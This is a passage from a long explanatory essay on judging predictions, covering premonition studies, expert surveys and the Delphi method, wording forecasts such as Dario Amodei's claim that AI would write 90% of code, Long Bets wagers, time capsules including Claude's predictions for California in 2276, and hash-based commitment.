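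The number of deaths is harder to dismiss. Clegg thinks people would invent a figure like 124 for a big disaster, given the size of planes at the time. But few crashes would have fitted as well, because Nicosia was then the sixth worst accident in aviation history. Still, a few close matches are likely among hundreds of premonitions, and Barker had not decided in advance how long to wait or which details had to agree. Other matches were much looser. One woman dreamed of a fire, and a department store in Brussels burned on the day she posted her letter.

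Middleton and Hencher's twelve matches are also hard to judge because Clegg found no count of their misses in Knight's book. Twelve matches would be impressive out of 40 premonitions but not out of 400.

Barker could have used the letters he already had to test whether the matches were luck. He could have given each letter a second, false date, picked at random from the same year, and asked someone who didn't know which date was real to search for matching events after both. If the false dates had produced about as many matches as the real ones, the letters would have contained no sign of foresight.

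Mossbridge, in *Sam Knight Details How Not to Build a Premonitions Bureau*, is much more sympathetic to precognition. She suggests that even 3% accuracy might be useful if software could pick out the people and premonitions most likely to be right. That could work only if some of the correct premonitions were due to something other than luck. Otherwise, the software would pick out people who had been lucky, and their next premonitions would be no more accurate than anyone else's.

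Researchers can also test for foresight by asking a comparison group for predictions. A project by Australian Skeptics graded more than 3,800 predictions that psychics made between 2000 and 2020 and found 11% correct, according to NZ Skeptics' *Skeptics study proves psychics fail … again and again and again*. In 2016, Australian Skeptics also had volunteers make educated guesses, and 27% of these came true, according to NZ Skeptics' *The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project* (2021). This comparison is useful, but the volunteers wrote their own predictions and may have chosen easier ones. Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997) compared experts with psychics and found that 16% of the experts' predictions were hits, against 6% of the psychics'. The experts made an average of 7.3 predictions each and the psychics 13.3, and the difference in hits was not statistically significant. Giving both groups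 the same questions would have removed any difference in difficulty.

### Why volunteers cannot speak for all experts

Elon University and the Pew Research Center have asked experts fixed questions since 2004, in surveys called canvassings. By 2020 they had run twelve, and four of them were about life in 2020. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, revisited eight of the predictions. In the 2009–10 canvassing, for example, 81% of the experts chose a statement that the internet would have enhanced human intelligence by 2020, and 16% chose the opposite.

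Fixed questions make answers easy to count and compare, which is why the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini used them in an online questionnaire about AI. But people then answer only what the organiser thought to ask. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had been optimistic about the internet's effect on intelligence, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion, which a question about intelligence was unlikely to bring up. A space for comments after each question helps, and the canvassings invited experts to comment.

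Vogels and colleagues are clear that the 81% describes only the people who answered. They drew their list of experts from several sources, including government bodies, technology businesses and think tanks, and the experts chose whether to reply. People with strong views about the internet, or with more free time, may have been more likely to do so.

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 experts, 300 reply, and 81% of those who reply (243 people) agree with a statement. If none of the other 700 agrees, the true share among those invited is 24%, and if all of them do, it is 94%. The true share is probably not at either extreme, but the organiser can't narrow the range using the replies alone.

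It is better to define the group by a rule that anyone can check, such as everyone who presented a paper at a certain conference last year. The organiser then invites a random sample, sends reminders and publishes the response rate. Some bias will remain, but readers can see how many people did not answer and compare their jobs and countries with those of the people who did.

### Names, payment and repeated questions

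Because the canvassings recorded the names of many respondents, Vogels and colleagues could interview some of them again years later. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had doubted in 2007–08 that the internet would make society more tolerant. In 2020 she said she had expected more polarisation but had not foreseen people living in separate "bifurcated realities". Grading her prediction only as right or wrong would have left this out. Names also let readers take a forecaster's record into account.

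People may protect their reputations if their names are published with their answers. An employee may not want to contradict an employer in public, and a well-known commentator may prefer a bold answer to an honest one. A good compromise is for the organiser to keep a private list of names and publish each person's answers under a permanent code. Respondents can then speak freely, and the organiser can still link this year's answers to last year's.

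Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to look things up and to say what they believe. It works best for questions that will be answered within a year or two, since few people will put in extra effort now for a small payment decades later. A single prize for the best forecaster can also encourage exaggeration. If most entrants give an event a 60% chance, someone who agrees with them may still say 100%, because saying 60% wouldn't set them apart. Dividing the money according to a suitable accuracy score reduces this temptation. A flat fee doesn't reward care, but it is simpler and may bring in people who would otherwise ignore the invitation.

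A one-time survey is cheap but shows expectations at only one moment. Repeating it can show whether they are changing, if the respondents are comparable. Each Elon and Pew canvassing had a different group of respondents, though some people took part regularly, so a change from one to the next could mean that people had changed their minds or that different people had answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again. But some will drop out, and practice may make those who stay unusual. Adding a new random group each year lets the organiser check for both effects.

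### The Delphi procedure

Experts can also learn from each other before they settle on an answer. In an ordinary meeting, though, the most senior or talkative person may sway everyone else. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi procedure in the 1950s to avoid this. It usually runs as follows:

1. The organiser recruits a panel and keeps each member's answers anonymous.
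2. Members answer the same questions alone, for example by giving the year in which they expect a certain invention.
3. The organiser works out the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and sends both to everyone.
4. Members answer again. Those whose answers fall outside the middle range give their reasons.
5. The organiser circulates the reasons without names, together with the new median and range, and members revise once more.
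6. The rounds end when answers stop moving much, or after a number that the organiser set at the start. The organiser reports the final median and the remaining spread.

Suppose seven members answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2050 and 2075. The median is 2038, and the middle range runs from 2032 to 2050. The member who said 2075 may know about an obstacle the others have overlooked, and some of them may move to later dates after reading that member's explanation. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, they can change their answers without embarrassment.

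But members may also move towards the median just because it is the median. The procedure makes this easier by asking only the outliers to explain their answers. Agreement at the end is therefore weak evidence that the group is right. The spread can shrink even if nobody changes their mind. If the member who said 2075 gets tired of explaining and leaves, the middle range of the other six answers is 2032 to 2040, less than half as wide as before. Organisers should publish the first-round answers next to the final ones and say how many people left. They could also ask some randomly chosen members to answer again without feedback, to see how much people revise on their own.

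### A small survey to repeat each year

One person with a spreadsheet could run a useful project along these lines:

1. Choose a group with a complete membership list, such as a professional association or the staff of a school district. Invite 200 people at random, and each year add 50 new ones.
2. Write ten questions and keep the wording identical every year. Five ask about the next twelve months, so that the first results arrive soon. The other five ask about a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, so that changes in the answers show how expectations shift as the date approaches.
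3. Ask for a probability or a number each time, without giving examples. Finish with one open question about what the survey has missed.
4. After the predictions, record each respondent's age group, occupation, field and country, how often they use the technology in question, and whether their income depends on it. Ask again every year, because people change jobs.
5. Give each person a permanent code and the same small fee.
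6. Before anyone answers, write down a baseline forecast for each question, such as "no change from last year", to compare with the respondents later.
7. Publish all the answers under the codes, along with the numbers of people who were invited, replied and dropped out. Show returning and new respondents separately.

With a 50% response rate, the first survey would have 100 respondents. That is too few to compare many small groups, such as young engineers with older ones, but enough to see a large shift in the whole group's expectations. The background questions become more useful with each year of surveys, because the organiser can check, for example, whether people whose income depends on a technology keep expecting too much of it.

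## Wording a prediction so that it can be judged

A survey can ask everyone the same question and still produce answers that nobody can grade. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) describes this problem with older forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. After looking into how well Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of innovations had held up, he searched for studies that had graded large collections of long-range forecasts, considered grading some himself, and paid a research team for a new study. He found it hard to learn much of value from this work, for seven reasons.

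### Seven obstacles, turned into rules

Someone writing a new prediction can turn each of Muehlhauser's reasons into a rule:

1. Use numbers instead of words such as "reliable" or "wide". A forecast from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the forecast came true in a different decade for each. A grader can still judge a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict, but the writer can't count on that.
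2. Look up the current figure in the source that will settle the question, and copy its definitions. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from the age of 15.
3. Give a probability, so that a grader can check calibration. Most of the forecasters Muehlhauser studied gave no confidence at all, or used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different things.
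4. Write down a baseline forecast, such as a continuing trend, to show how hard the question was. Another option is a fixed set of answers that covers every possibility without overlap, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock used in his study of political experts. If a country's borders can expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess has one chance in three.
5. Announce who will check the forecast and when. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them, so the forecasters may have had little reason to take care.
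6. To compare forecasting methods, assign people to them at random and give everyone the same questions. Otherwise a method may look good only because better forecasters chose it.
7. Ask about the kind of event and the length of time that matter for the decision. Most forecasts in Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, looked one to six months ahead, so they reveal little about what people can foresee in ten years.

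Even a numerical forecast can leave room for argument. Muehlhauser counts a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 as precise enough to judge. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was strictly wrong, but many graders would accept it because it was within 5%. The forecaster could have prevented this disagreement by giving a range.

### The parts of a judgeable prediction

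Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true. Another of Muehlhauser's examples from 1964 has almost none: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Even the dates are unclear, since they could mean that such forecasts would arrive at some point in those years or that people would use them throughout. A judgeable version might have had these parts:

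- Event: the US Weather Bureau forecasts Chicago's daily high temperature three days ahead.
- Threshold: the forecasts are wrong by less than 5°F on average over a calendar year.
- Deadline: this happens in at least one calendar year from 1972 to 1988.
- Source of truth: the Bureau's archived forecasts and the readings from the city's official weather station.
- Probability: 80%.
- Judge: a meteorologist from outside the Bureau, whom the American Meteorological Society picks in January 1989.
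- Fallback: if another body takes over the Bureau's work, use that body's forecasts. If the station moves, use its replacement. If the records no longer exist, the prediction is void.

The fallback would have mattered within six years, because the Weather Bureau became the National Weather Service in 1970. Other changes to places and institutions can be harder to handle than a new name. One of the precise forecasts on Muehlhauser's list, made in 1967, gives the installed power of the European Economic Community in 2000. The Community had six members in 1967, but by 2000 it was part of a European Union of fifteen. A grader has to guess whether to add up the original six countries or all fifteen, and the totals would be very different.

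Forecasters can judge their own predictions, as the yearly State of AI Report does, but an outsider has less reason to be lenient.

### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

Asked about jobs at a public meeting in Washington in March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought that in three to six months the world would reach the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what an app was for and judge whether its design was secure. He gave no probability for the forecast about code, though earlier in the conversation he had put his confidence in a broader forecast, about models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, at 70 or 80%.

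The wording changed within days. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption in the same article dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast.

"The code" could mean several things. If the deadline is September 2025, the verdict depends on the reading:

- All code written anywhere: a miss. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found after six months that it had not come true, while noting how hard the share is to measure. The best evidence is indirect. In a survey that EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Google put its own share of new code at 50% that autumn.
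- Code that Anthropic merged, meaning that it accepted the code into a shared codebase: probably a miss. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% a little over seven months after the prediction, partly on the basis of private conversations with Anthropic employees.
- Code that some teams at Anthropic merged: a hit, if Redwood Research is right that a minority of teams had reached about 90%.
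- All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once and never merge: possibly a hit. Redwood Research thought this share was closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure.
- Code weighted by its economic value: no verdict, because nobody has the data. A reader of jessicata's post suggested something like this reading because Amodei had been talking about jobs. She had rejected a plain count of lines, since a simple script can produce any number of them.
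- Code that no person reviewed: a miss, but an unreasonable reading, since Amodei expected programmers to keep checking the work. Google's engineers still had to approve AI-written code in April 2026, when its share had reached 75%.

Amodei later defended the prediction in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Most graders, including AI Forecast Ledger (2026), have called the prediction a miss. Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, gave it an F when asked by The Information. A miss seems right, because listeners would most naturally have taken the prediction to mean the whole industry or, at the narrowest, Anthropic as a whole.

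Later figures from Anthropic show why a prediction should name the source that will be used to judge it. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company said that AI wrote more than 80% of the code going into its production codebase. The Decoder reported this with a headline figure of over 90%, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

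Calling the prediction a "miss" also leaves out how much changed. The Decoder reported that Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. If it was about 50% by October, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by slightly more than Amodei's.

He could have worded the prediction like this:

> During September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into the repositories on the attached list. Every line added or changed counts, except blank lines and files copied from outside the company. A line is AI-written if a language model produced it and nobody altered it before merging, even if a person requested and reviewed it. The auditor named below will calculate the share from Anthropic's records and publish it by 31 October 2025. The auditor's decision is final. If the company does not supply complete records, the prediction is a miss.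 The probability that the prediction comes true is 65%.

The 65% is Redwood Research's guess at what Amodei's words implied. If the records are missing, the prediction counts as wrong, because Amodei runs the company that holds them and could otherwise avoid a bad result by keeping them private. Anthropic would also have had to start labelling AI-written lines before September, since an auditor can't reliably identify them afterwards. This version covers only Anthropic, so a forecast about the whole industry would need its own question, perhaps about the average answer in a named yearly survey.

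### Long Bets

People who disagree about the future have good reason to look for loopholes in each other's wording. The non-profit Long Now Foundation's website, Long Bets, makes use of this incentive. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly launched it in 2002, and Wired reported at the time that they hoped to bring money and accountability into public debate.

Anyone can publish a prediction on Long Bets for $50 if it concerns something important to society or science and looks at least two years ahead. The predictor must use their real name and explain why they expect to be right. A challenger gives the opposing reasons. Once the two agree on terms, each stakes the same amount, at least $200, and names a charity to receive the winnings. There are no partial wins. The bettors decide who won if both are alive at the end and agree. Otherwise, the foundation that runs Long Bets decides.

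Because the stakes are equal, a bet shows which side each person is on but not how sure they are, and it discourages people who are only slightly sure. The foundation invests the money and keeps half of the growth, so jefftk (2019) asked, in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, how confident a bettor has to be before a bet does more for their charity than investing the money for it.

Suppose each side stakes $200 for ten years and the investments grow by 5% a year. The $400 becomes about $652, the foundation takes half of the $252 growth, and the winner's charity gets about $526. If the bettor instead invested their own $200 for the charity at the same rate, the charity would get about $326 for certain. The bettor therefore needs to be at least 62% sure of winning (326 ÷ 526). Over 27 years, the required confidence rises to 79%. Compulsory even odds also discourage anyone who thinks an event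 is unlikely but more likely than most people suppose. Gwern judges in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the site never really caught on, partly because it was almost unusable for several years.

Even two careful people can agree on terms that fail to settle who won a bet. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Covid then killed well over a million people, so the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and the terms did not state what evidence would settle that. In 2022 the two men added a rule that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

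The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes there was a leak, expected Pinker to win because the agencies would stay silent. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker also expected to win, even though he told Ridley he put the probability of a leak at 60%. The new rule made the bet easy to settle, but the result depended more on whether the agencies were willing to take a position than on whether Rees's prediction was right.

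### The bet on the Turing test

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, the first on the site, has unusually detailed terms. The stakes are $20,000 in total. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, word the prediction as "By 2029", which might mean by the start of that year. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, removes the doubt by giving the computer until the end of 2029. The test works as follows:

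1. A committee of three runs it. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three people, called foils, who will compete with the computer. The judges should not know the foils.
3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and each of the foils for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. All four may invent a life history.
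4. Each judge decides whether each of the four is human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

The computer has to pass both parts. Suspicious judges might call everyone a machine and generous ones might call everyone human, but in the ranking they still have to place the computer above or below real people.

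The rules also define words whose meaning could change in 27 years. A "human" is a person as people understood the term in 2001, without brain implants or genetic enhancement beyond that year's level, and the chat must be instant messaging as it was then. If Kurzweil or Kapor is no longer available, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views, guided by the essay he published with the bet. The two men can change the general rules only if the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to what Turing intended. The general rules leave some gaps, such as how many of the three or more trials in each session the computer has to pass, which the committee will have to decide.

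The bet's page showed no winner in April 2026. Claims that a machine has passed some other version of the test don't settle the bet. After one such claim, about the chatbot Eugene Goostman, *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a similar disagreement over whether language models have already passed. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning in September 2025. For him to win, an AI has to imitate a person well enough, and somebody also has to assemble the committee, judges and foils and hold the test by the end of 2029.

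### When a precise question misses the point

In February 2011 the web developer Jeremy Keith predicted on Long Bets that the web address of his own prediction would no longer work in eleven years. He was worried about link rot, the tendency of links to stop working. Matthew Haughey, the founder of the website MetaFilter, took the other side. The address still worked in February 2022, so Haughey won and $1,000 went to the Internet Archive. Nobody could dispute the result, but it showed almost nothing about the rest of the web. According to the Long Now Foundation, Haughey thought the bet had really been about whether the Long Bets site would survive, and Keith still found the lifetime of web addresses "shockingly short".

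In Whole Lotta Nothing's *On a long bet*, Haughey suggests that a better question would be whether more than half of the outside links in a set of old posts still work after eleven years. That question is just as easy to judge and much closer to Keith's worry, but it would still need a definition of "work". A 2021 study that the Long Now Foundation cites found that a quarter of the links to specific pages in *New York Times* articles from 1998 to 2019 were dead. In a smaller sample of links that still opened, one in eight led to a page whose content had changed significantly.

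The question about AI's share of code has the same weakness. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A commenter on the post replied that anything below a fourfold gain would be surprising. Both could accept the audit's results and still disagree about how much AI had helped programmers.

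Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, give a reason to expect such a gap. They studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes in firms that had adopted them with changes in those that had not yet done so. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into more finished software or changes in employment. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

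For this reason a writer should record what they expect, and why, in plain words next to the precise question. Kapor argued that a computer couldn't learn human experience from books, because people never write most of it down. Kurzweil expected engineers to work out how the brain produces intelligence, perhaps with the help of scanners the size of blood cells. Engineers built today's language models without scanning brains, training them mostly on text. If one of these models passes the test, Kurzweil will win the bet despite being wrong about how it would happen, and readers will know this only because Long Bets made him give his reasons.

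Free text is also useful when the most important expectation is hard to word precisely. Muehlhauser says that most of his organisation's forecasts are imprecise, because the things that matter most to a grant are often impossible or impractical to define. He thinks such forecasts can still be worth recording, even if nobody can grade them later. A human judge could decide almost any vague forecast, but he notes that this can cost too much. If a prediction has both a precise question and free text, the writer should state that only the question will be used to judge it, so that a disappointed forecaster can't appeal to what they really meant.

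Several narrow questions can cover more of a broad claim than one can. Someone who thinks that AI will take over most programming by the end of 2028 could predict that, by then:

- AI will write at least 90% of merged lines at ten named companies.
- AI will complete, without help, half of a fixed set of software tasks that take a skilled person a week.
- Those companies will finish twice as many planned projects per engineer as in 2025.
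- Official statistics will show at least 20% fewer employed programmers than in 2025.

If the first two come true and the others don't, AI can write software but has not yet replaced the people who make it. The answer to a single question about lines of code would not have shown whether AI had replaced them.

The writer also has to decide in advance how many of the answers make the broad claim true. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected AI to advance slowly, bet that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. The list included a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. The chance of losing such a bet depends heavily on the length of the list. If each milestone has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least two occur is 8% for a list of five and 26% for a list of ten. In practice, milestones often depend on the same advances,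 so they tend to occur together or not at all.

Barnett later concluded that they would probably lose. In a comment on the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said they might still avoid losing if researchers stopped publishing results on the benchmarks that the bet used.

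## Fixing the date and keeping the record safe

Nobody can check a prediction later if they can't find it. *Burying the Evidence* (Stimpson, 2026) cites an estimate by the historian Paul Hudson that about nine in ten time capsules are lost, stolen or forgotten. Hudson co-founded the International Time Capsule Society, which keeps a worldwide register of capsules, so his guess is better informed than most, but it is still a guess because nobody can count the capsules that everyone has forgotten.

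### Lost, flooded and forgotten capsules

The largest loss that Stimpson describes dates from the American bicentennial in 1976. Five caravans of covered wagons crossed the country to Valley Forge, Pennsylvania, and along the way about 22 million people signed scrolls rededicating themselves to the principles of the country's founders. A moving van carried each caravan's scrolls. The organisers planned to microfilm the scrolls in Pennsylvania and bury them in an aluminium capsule until 2076. After President Gerald Ford signed one at Valley Forge, all of the scrolls, about 917,000, disappeared, and nobody has found them since.

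The organisers left copying the scrolls until the end of the journey, so the originals were probably the only record. The scrolls held a pledge rather than predictions, but anyone storing predictions could make the same mistake.

Other capsules stay where people put them but get wet. In 1976 families in Whitfield County, Georgia, could pay five dollars to put keepsakes in a concrete vault, which the organisers buried in front of the courthouse in Dalton. Monavista Daily's *В США прошло вскрытие капсулы времени, пролежавшей под землей 50 лет* (2026), a Russian summary of a *People* magazine report, says water had soaked most of the contents. When the county opened the vault on 30 June 2026, people could still recognise rugs, letters, coins, soft-drink bottles and a roll of film, according to WGOW-FM's *Time Capsule Opens After Decades* (2026). One letter was from a couple to their sons, who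 were five and one when the vault was sealed. The father had died in 2002, and the mother had forgotten the letter.

The county plans to bury another capsule, which WGOW-FM says will stay sealed until 2074. That is an unusual year for an anniversary and may be a mistake for 2076. An error like this could lead people to open the capsule in the wrong year, so it helps to record the opening date in more than one place.

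The Environmental Protection Agency also buried a capsule in 1976, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and promised to open it in 2026. That June, Turner (2026) reported in *50 years on, an EPA time capsule at the Kennedy Space Center* that the agency might not keep its promise.

Some capsules survive until their opening date. Visitors to the 1876 Centennial Exhibition signed leather-bound volumes that went into the Century Safe, which was more than five feet high. American Heritage's *Capsule History* records that the safe stood under the steps of the US Capitol and that officials opened it on schedule in 1976. It was hard to lose because it was large, above ground, and in a building that was likely to stay in use. A school capsule in Rancho Santa Fe, California, survived for a different reason, one that would not work over a hundred years. Coffey (2026), in *50-year-old bicentennial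 time capsule opened in Rancho Santa Fe*, reported that the teacher and students who had filled it during the bicentennial era were still around to open it fifty years later.

### The America250 capsule

In 2016 Congress passed a law requiring a new national time capsule, to be buried in Philadelphia on 4 July 2026 and dug up on 4 July 2276. CBS News' *Do not open until July 4, 2276* (2026) quotes the law's list of contents, which includes books, manuscripts and "relics". The project manager, Tom Medema, had reason to worry about water. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Indigenous Art, an Eagle Feather and a 3D Rendering*, he describes an earlier metal box that was full of silt when opened, with some coins at the bottom and no way to tell what else it had held.

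Engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, built the new capsule. *A diamond, a whale bone and lots of letters* (Ramer, 2026) reports that they chose a steel cylinder because square edges tend to crack. The heat of ordinary welding would have damaged the contents, so they sealed the lid by squeezing a ring of indium wire between it and the body. Indium is a soft metal that fills tiny gaps under pressure. The ends of the wire also weld together at room temperature, according to Popular Science's *Do not open until July 4, 2276*.

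A steel bell jar, open at the bottom, covers the capsule. NIST's *Building America’s Time Capsule* compares it to an upturned bucket pushed into a swimming pool, where the trapped air keeps water from filling it. The jar needs no pump or power supply that could break down. Before sealing the capsule, staff kept the boxed items at 35% relative humidity for at least two days, moist enough to stop them from crumbling but dry enough to prevent damp.

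Michael Berilla, who led the team, said that Philadelphia would have to be under six feet of water before any could get into the capsule. The capsule is ten feet down, so such a flood would put about sixteen feet of water above it and compress the trapped air to about two-thirds of its normal volume. A short flood should therefore do no harm. Groundwater that stayed for decades might be more dangerous, because the trapped air would slowly dissolve in it, leaving only the indium seal to keep the capsule dry.

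The organisers also took steps to keep the capsule from being forgotten. According to America250 (2026), the body that Congress put in charge of the anniversary, the National Park Service will record the planned opening in the park's official management records. The Park Service may not exist in 2276, but whoever takes over the park will probably take over its files. America250 has also published a list of the contents, so people will know what was in the capsule even if water ruins it.

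The contents include letters, student essays, an iPhone 17 Pro Max and a vial of synthetic DNA that encodes documents from the Library of Congress. Kansas sent little more than a page listing the commissioners who organised its celebrations. California sent seven items, including a chip from a quantum computer and a set of predictions by Anthropic's Claude.

### What anyone could grade in Claude's predictions

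Someone in California asked Claude to predict what the state would be like 250 years after 4 July 2026. The result, *California, 2276* (California Governor's Office, 2026), is written as a newspaper feature from 4 July 2276 and is labelled "speculative journalism". It quotes a politician from 2241, Premier Isadora Chen-Nakamura. In this respect it resembles the stories that people sent to the *Chicago Times-Herald* in 1896, but it also contains dates and figures that a grader could use. *America's Time Capsule for 2276 Includes Futuristic Predictions From Claude* (Novak, 2026) quotes much of it.

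| Claim | Earliest verdict | What a grader would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The Sierra Nevada snowpack collapses in the 2060s | End of 2069 | How large a fall counts as a collapse, and how long it must last |
| An agreement of 2089 leads California into a union with Oregon, Washington and British Columbia | End of 2089 | Whether a similar union under another name counts |
| By then the sea has risen by three feet | End of 2089 | The starting year and the tide gauge |
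| Freeways become parks and pneumatic freight routes in the 2130s | End of 2139 | How many freeways must change |
| Towers from Pasadena through Glendale house eleven million people | 2276 | The boundary of the area |
| Agriculture is 90% automated | 2276 | Whether this means 90% of the work, the farms or the output |

Grading can begin before 2276 because the governor's office has posted the text online. Graders should judge each claim separately, since calling the whole story wrong would reveal very little. If the text contained ten independent claims, each with a 30% chance of coming true, about three would come true on average, but the chance of all ten coming true would be roughly six in a million.

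A bigger problem is that one answer from a language model is a single draw from many possible answers. The same prompt might produce a prediction of secession one time and of a loyal, prosperous state the next. *Every State's 'America 250' Time Capsule Contributions, Ranked* (Novak, 2026) reproduces the official description, which gives the prompt but not the version of Claude or the number of attempts. Novak also asked the governor's office whether anyone had altered the text and received no reply. A better record would have included the model and version, the settings, and, say, a hundred unedited answers to the same prompt, along with the model's probability for each of a few fixed questions.

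The text may be more useful to historians. The official description calls it a "tangible representation of AI in 2026", and some of its ideas are much older than AI. Novak traces the proposal for a separate country on the Pacific coast back to the nineteenth century. The freight tubes resemble the pneumatic tubes that Watkins predicted in 1900 would deliver hot meals.

### Keeping digital records

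Claude's text is on archival paper, which people will be able to read in 2276 if it stays dry. The iPhone's contents will be harder to read, because its battery will have died long before then and readers will need a way to power it and get past its software. Plain text is the safest digital format because almost any program can open it. PDF/A, a version of PDF designed for archives, is a reasonable choice when the layout matters. A printed copy of a short prediction costs almost nothing.

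Someone who publishes a prediction online should save the page in a web archive the same day. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, for instance, stores a copy with the time of capture, so readers don't have to trust the author's date. But site owners can ask the archive to remove pages, and it doesn't always capture pages properly, so a second archive and a downloaded copy are useful backups.

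Several copies are much safer than one if no single event can destroy them all. Suppose a library has a 30% chance of losing a file over fifty years. If three libraries each hold a copy and their losses are independent, the chance that all three lose it is 2.7%. Three folders with the same cloud company are closer to one copy, since the company could delete them all over a single unpaid bill. Burial is much less reliable. If each capsule has a 90% chance of going missing, as Hudson's estimate suggests, it would take 29 capsules to bring the chance of losing every copy below 5%.

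Somebody also has to be responsible for remembering that the files exist. This custodian should be an office, such as "the county archivist", because people retire and die. The author can send the custodian the opening date, the location of every copy and instructions for grading, and ask for a yearly check that the files are still readable. A calendar reminder is enough for a prediction about next year, but for one about 2060, tying the check to something the institution already does every year, such as its annual report, is safer.

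MIT's Sloan School of Management took on an extra risk in 1999 when it encrypted a "Digital Time Capsule". According to InternetNews' *MIT Digital Time Capsule Captures Internet Business 1999* (1999), the capsule held dozens of predictions about the internet in 2004, by contributors including Bill Gates, Kofi Annan and Martha Stewart. The school planned to seal it "in the cornerstone" of its new website and open it in 2004. It is unclear whether anyone opened it. If nobody did, that would be a pity, because it would be interesting to see who expected the dot-com crash of the intervening years.

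Unlike a building with a cornerstone, a website has no lasting place to keep a record, and schools redesign their sites every few years. If the file is encrypted, the custodian also has to keep the key. If the file and the key each have an independent 80% chance of surviving, there is only a 64% chance that the predictions can be read.

### Proving a date without revealing the text

An author may want to be able to prove later that they made a prediction today, without letting anyone read it yet. Seventeenth-century scientists used anagrams for this. In 1610 Galileo sent out the scrambled letters of a Latin sentence about Saturn. Johannes Kepler rearranged them, not quite exactly, into a sentence about two moons of Mars. His mistake shows that the same letters can make more than one message, so a dishonest author could wait and choose whichever turned out to be right.

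A cryptographic hash solves this problem. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text of any length. One common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can recover the text from its hash except by guessing, and finding a second text with the same hash is impractical.

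The procedure is:

1. Write the full prediction, including the resolution criteria and your name.
2. Add a long random string, such as 32 random characters from 0–9 and a–f.
3. Calculate the hash of the whole text, including the random string.
4. Publish the hash somewhere with a date that you can't change, such as a newspaper or a page that two web archives have saved.
5. Store the exact text and the random string in several places. If you lose either, or change a single space, the hash will be worthless.
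6. On the announced date, publish the text and the string. Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with the one you published.

The name in step 1 stops anyone else from claiming the prediction later. Newspapers are useful for step 4 because libraries hold many copies that nobody can secretly alter. The company Surety began printing hashes in the *New York Times* in the 1990s for this reason.

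The random string matters because most predictions are easy to guess. Suppose someone publishes the hash of a sentence naming the winner of the next presidential election. A reader could list a thousand possible winners and a thousand wordings, and an ordinary computer could test all million combinations in about a second. A random string of 32 characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

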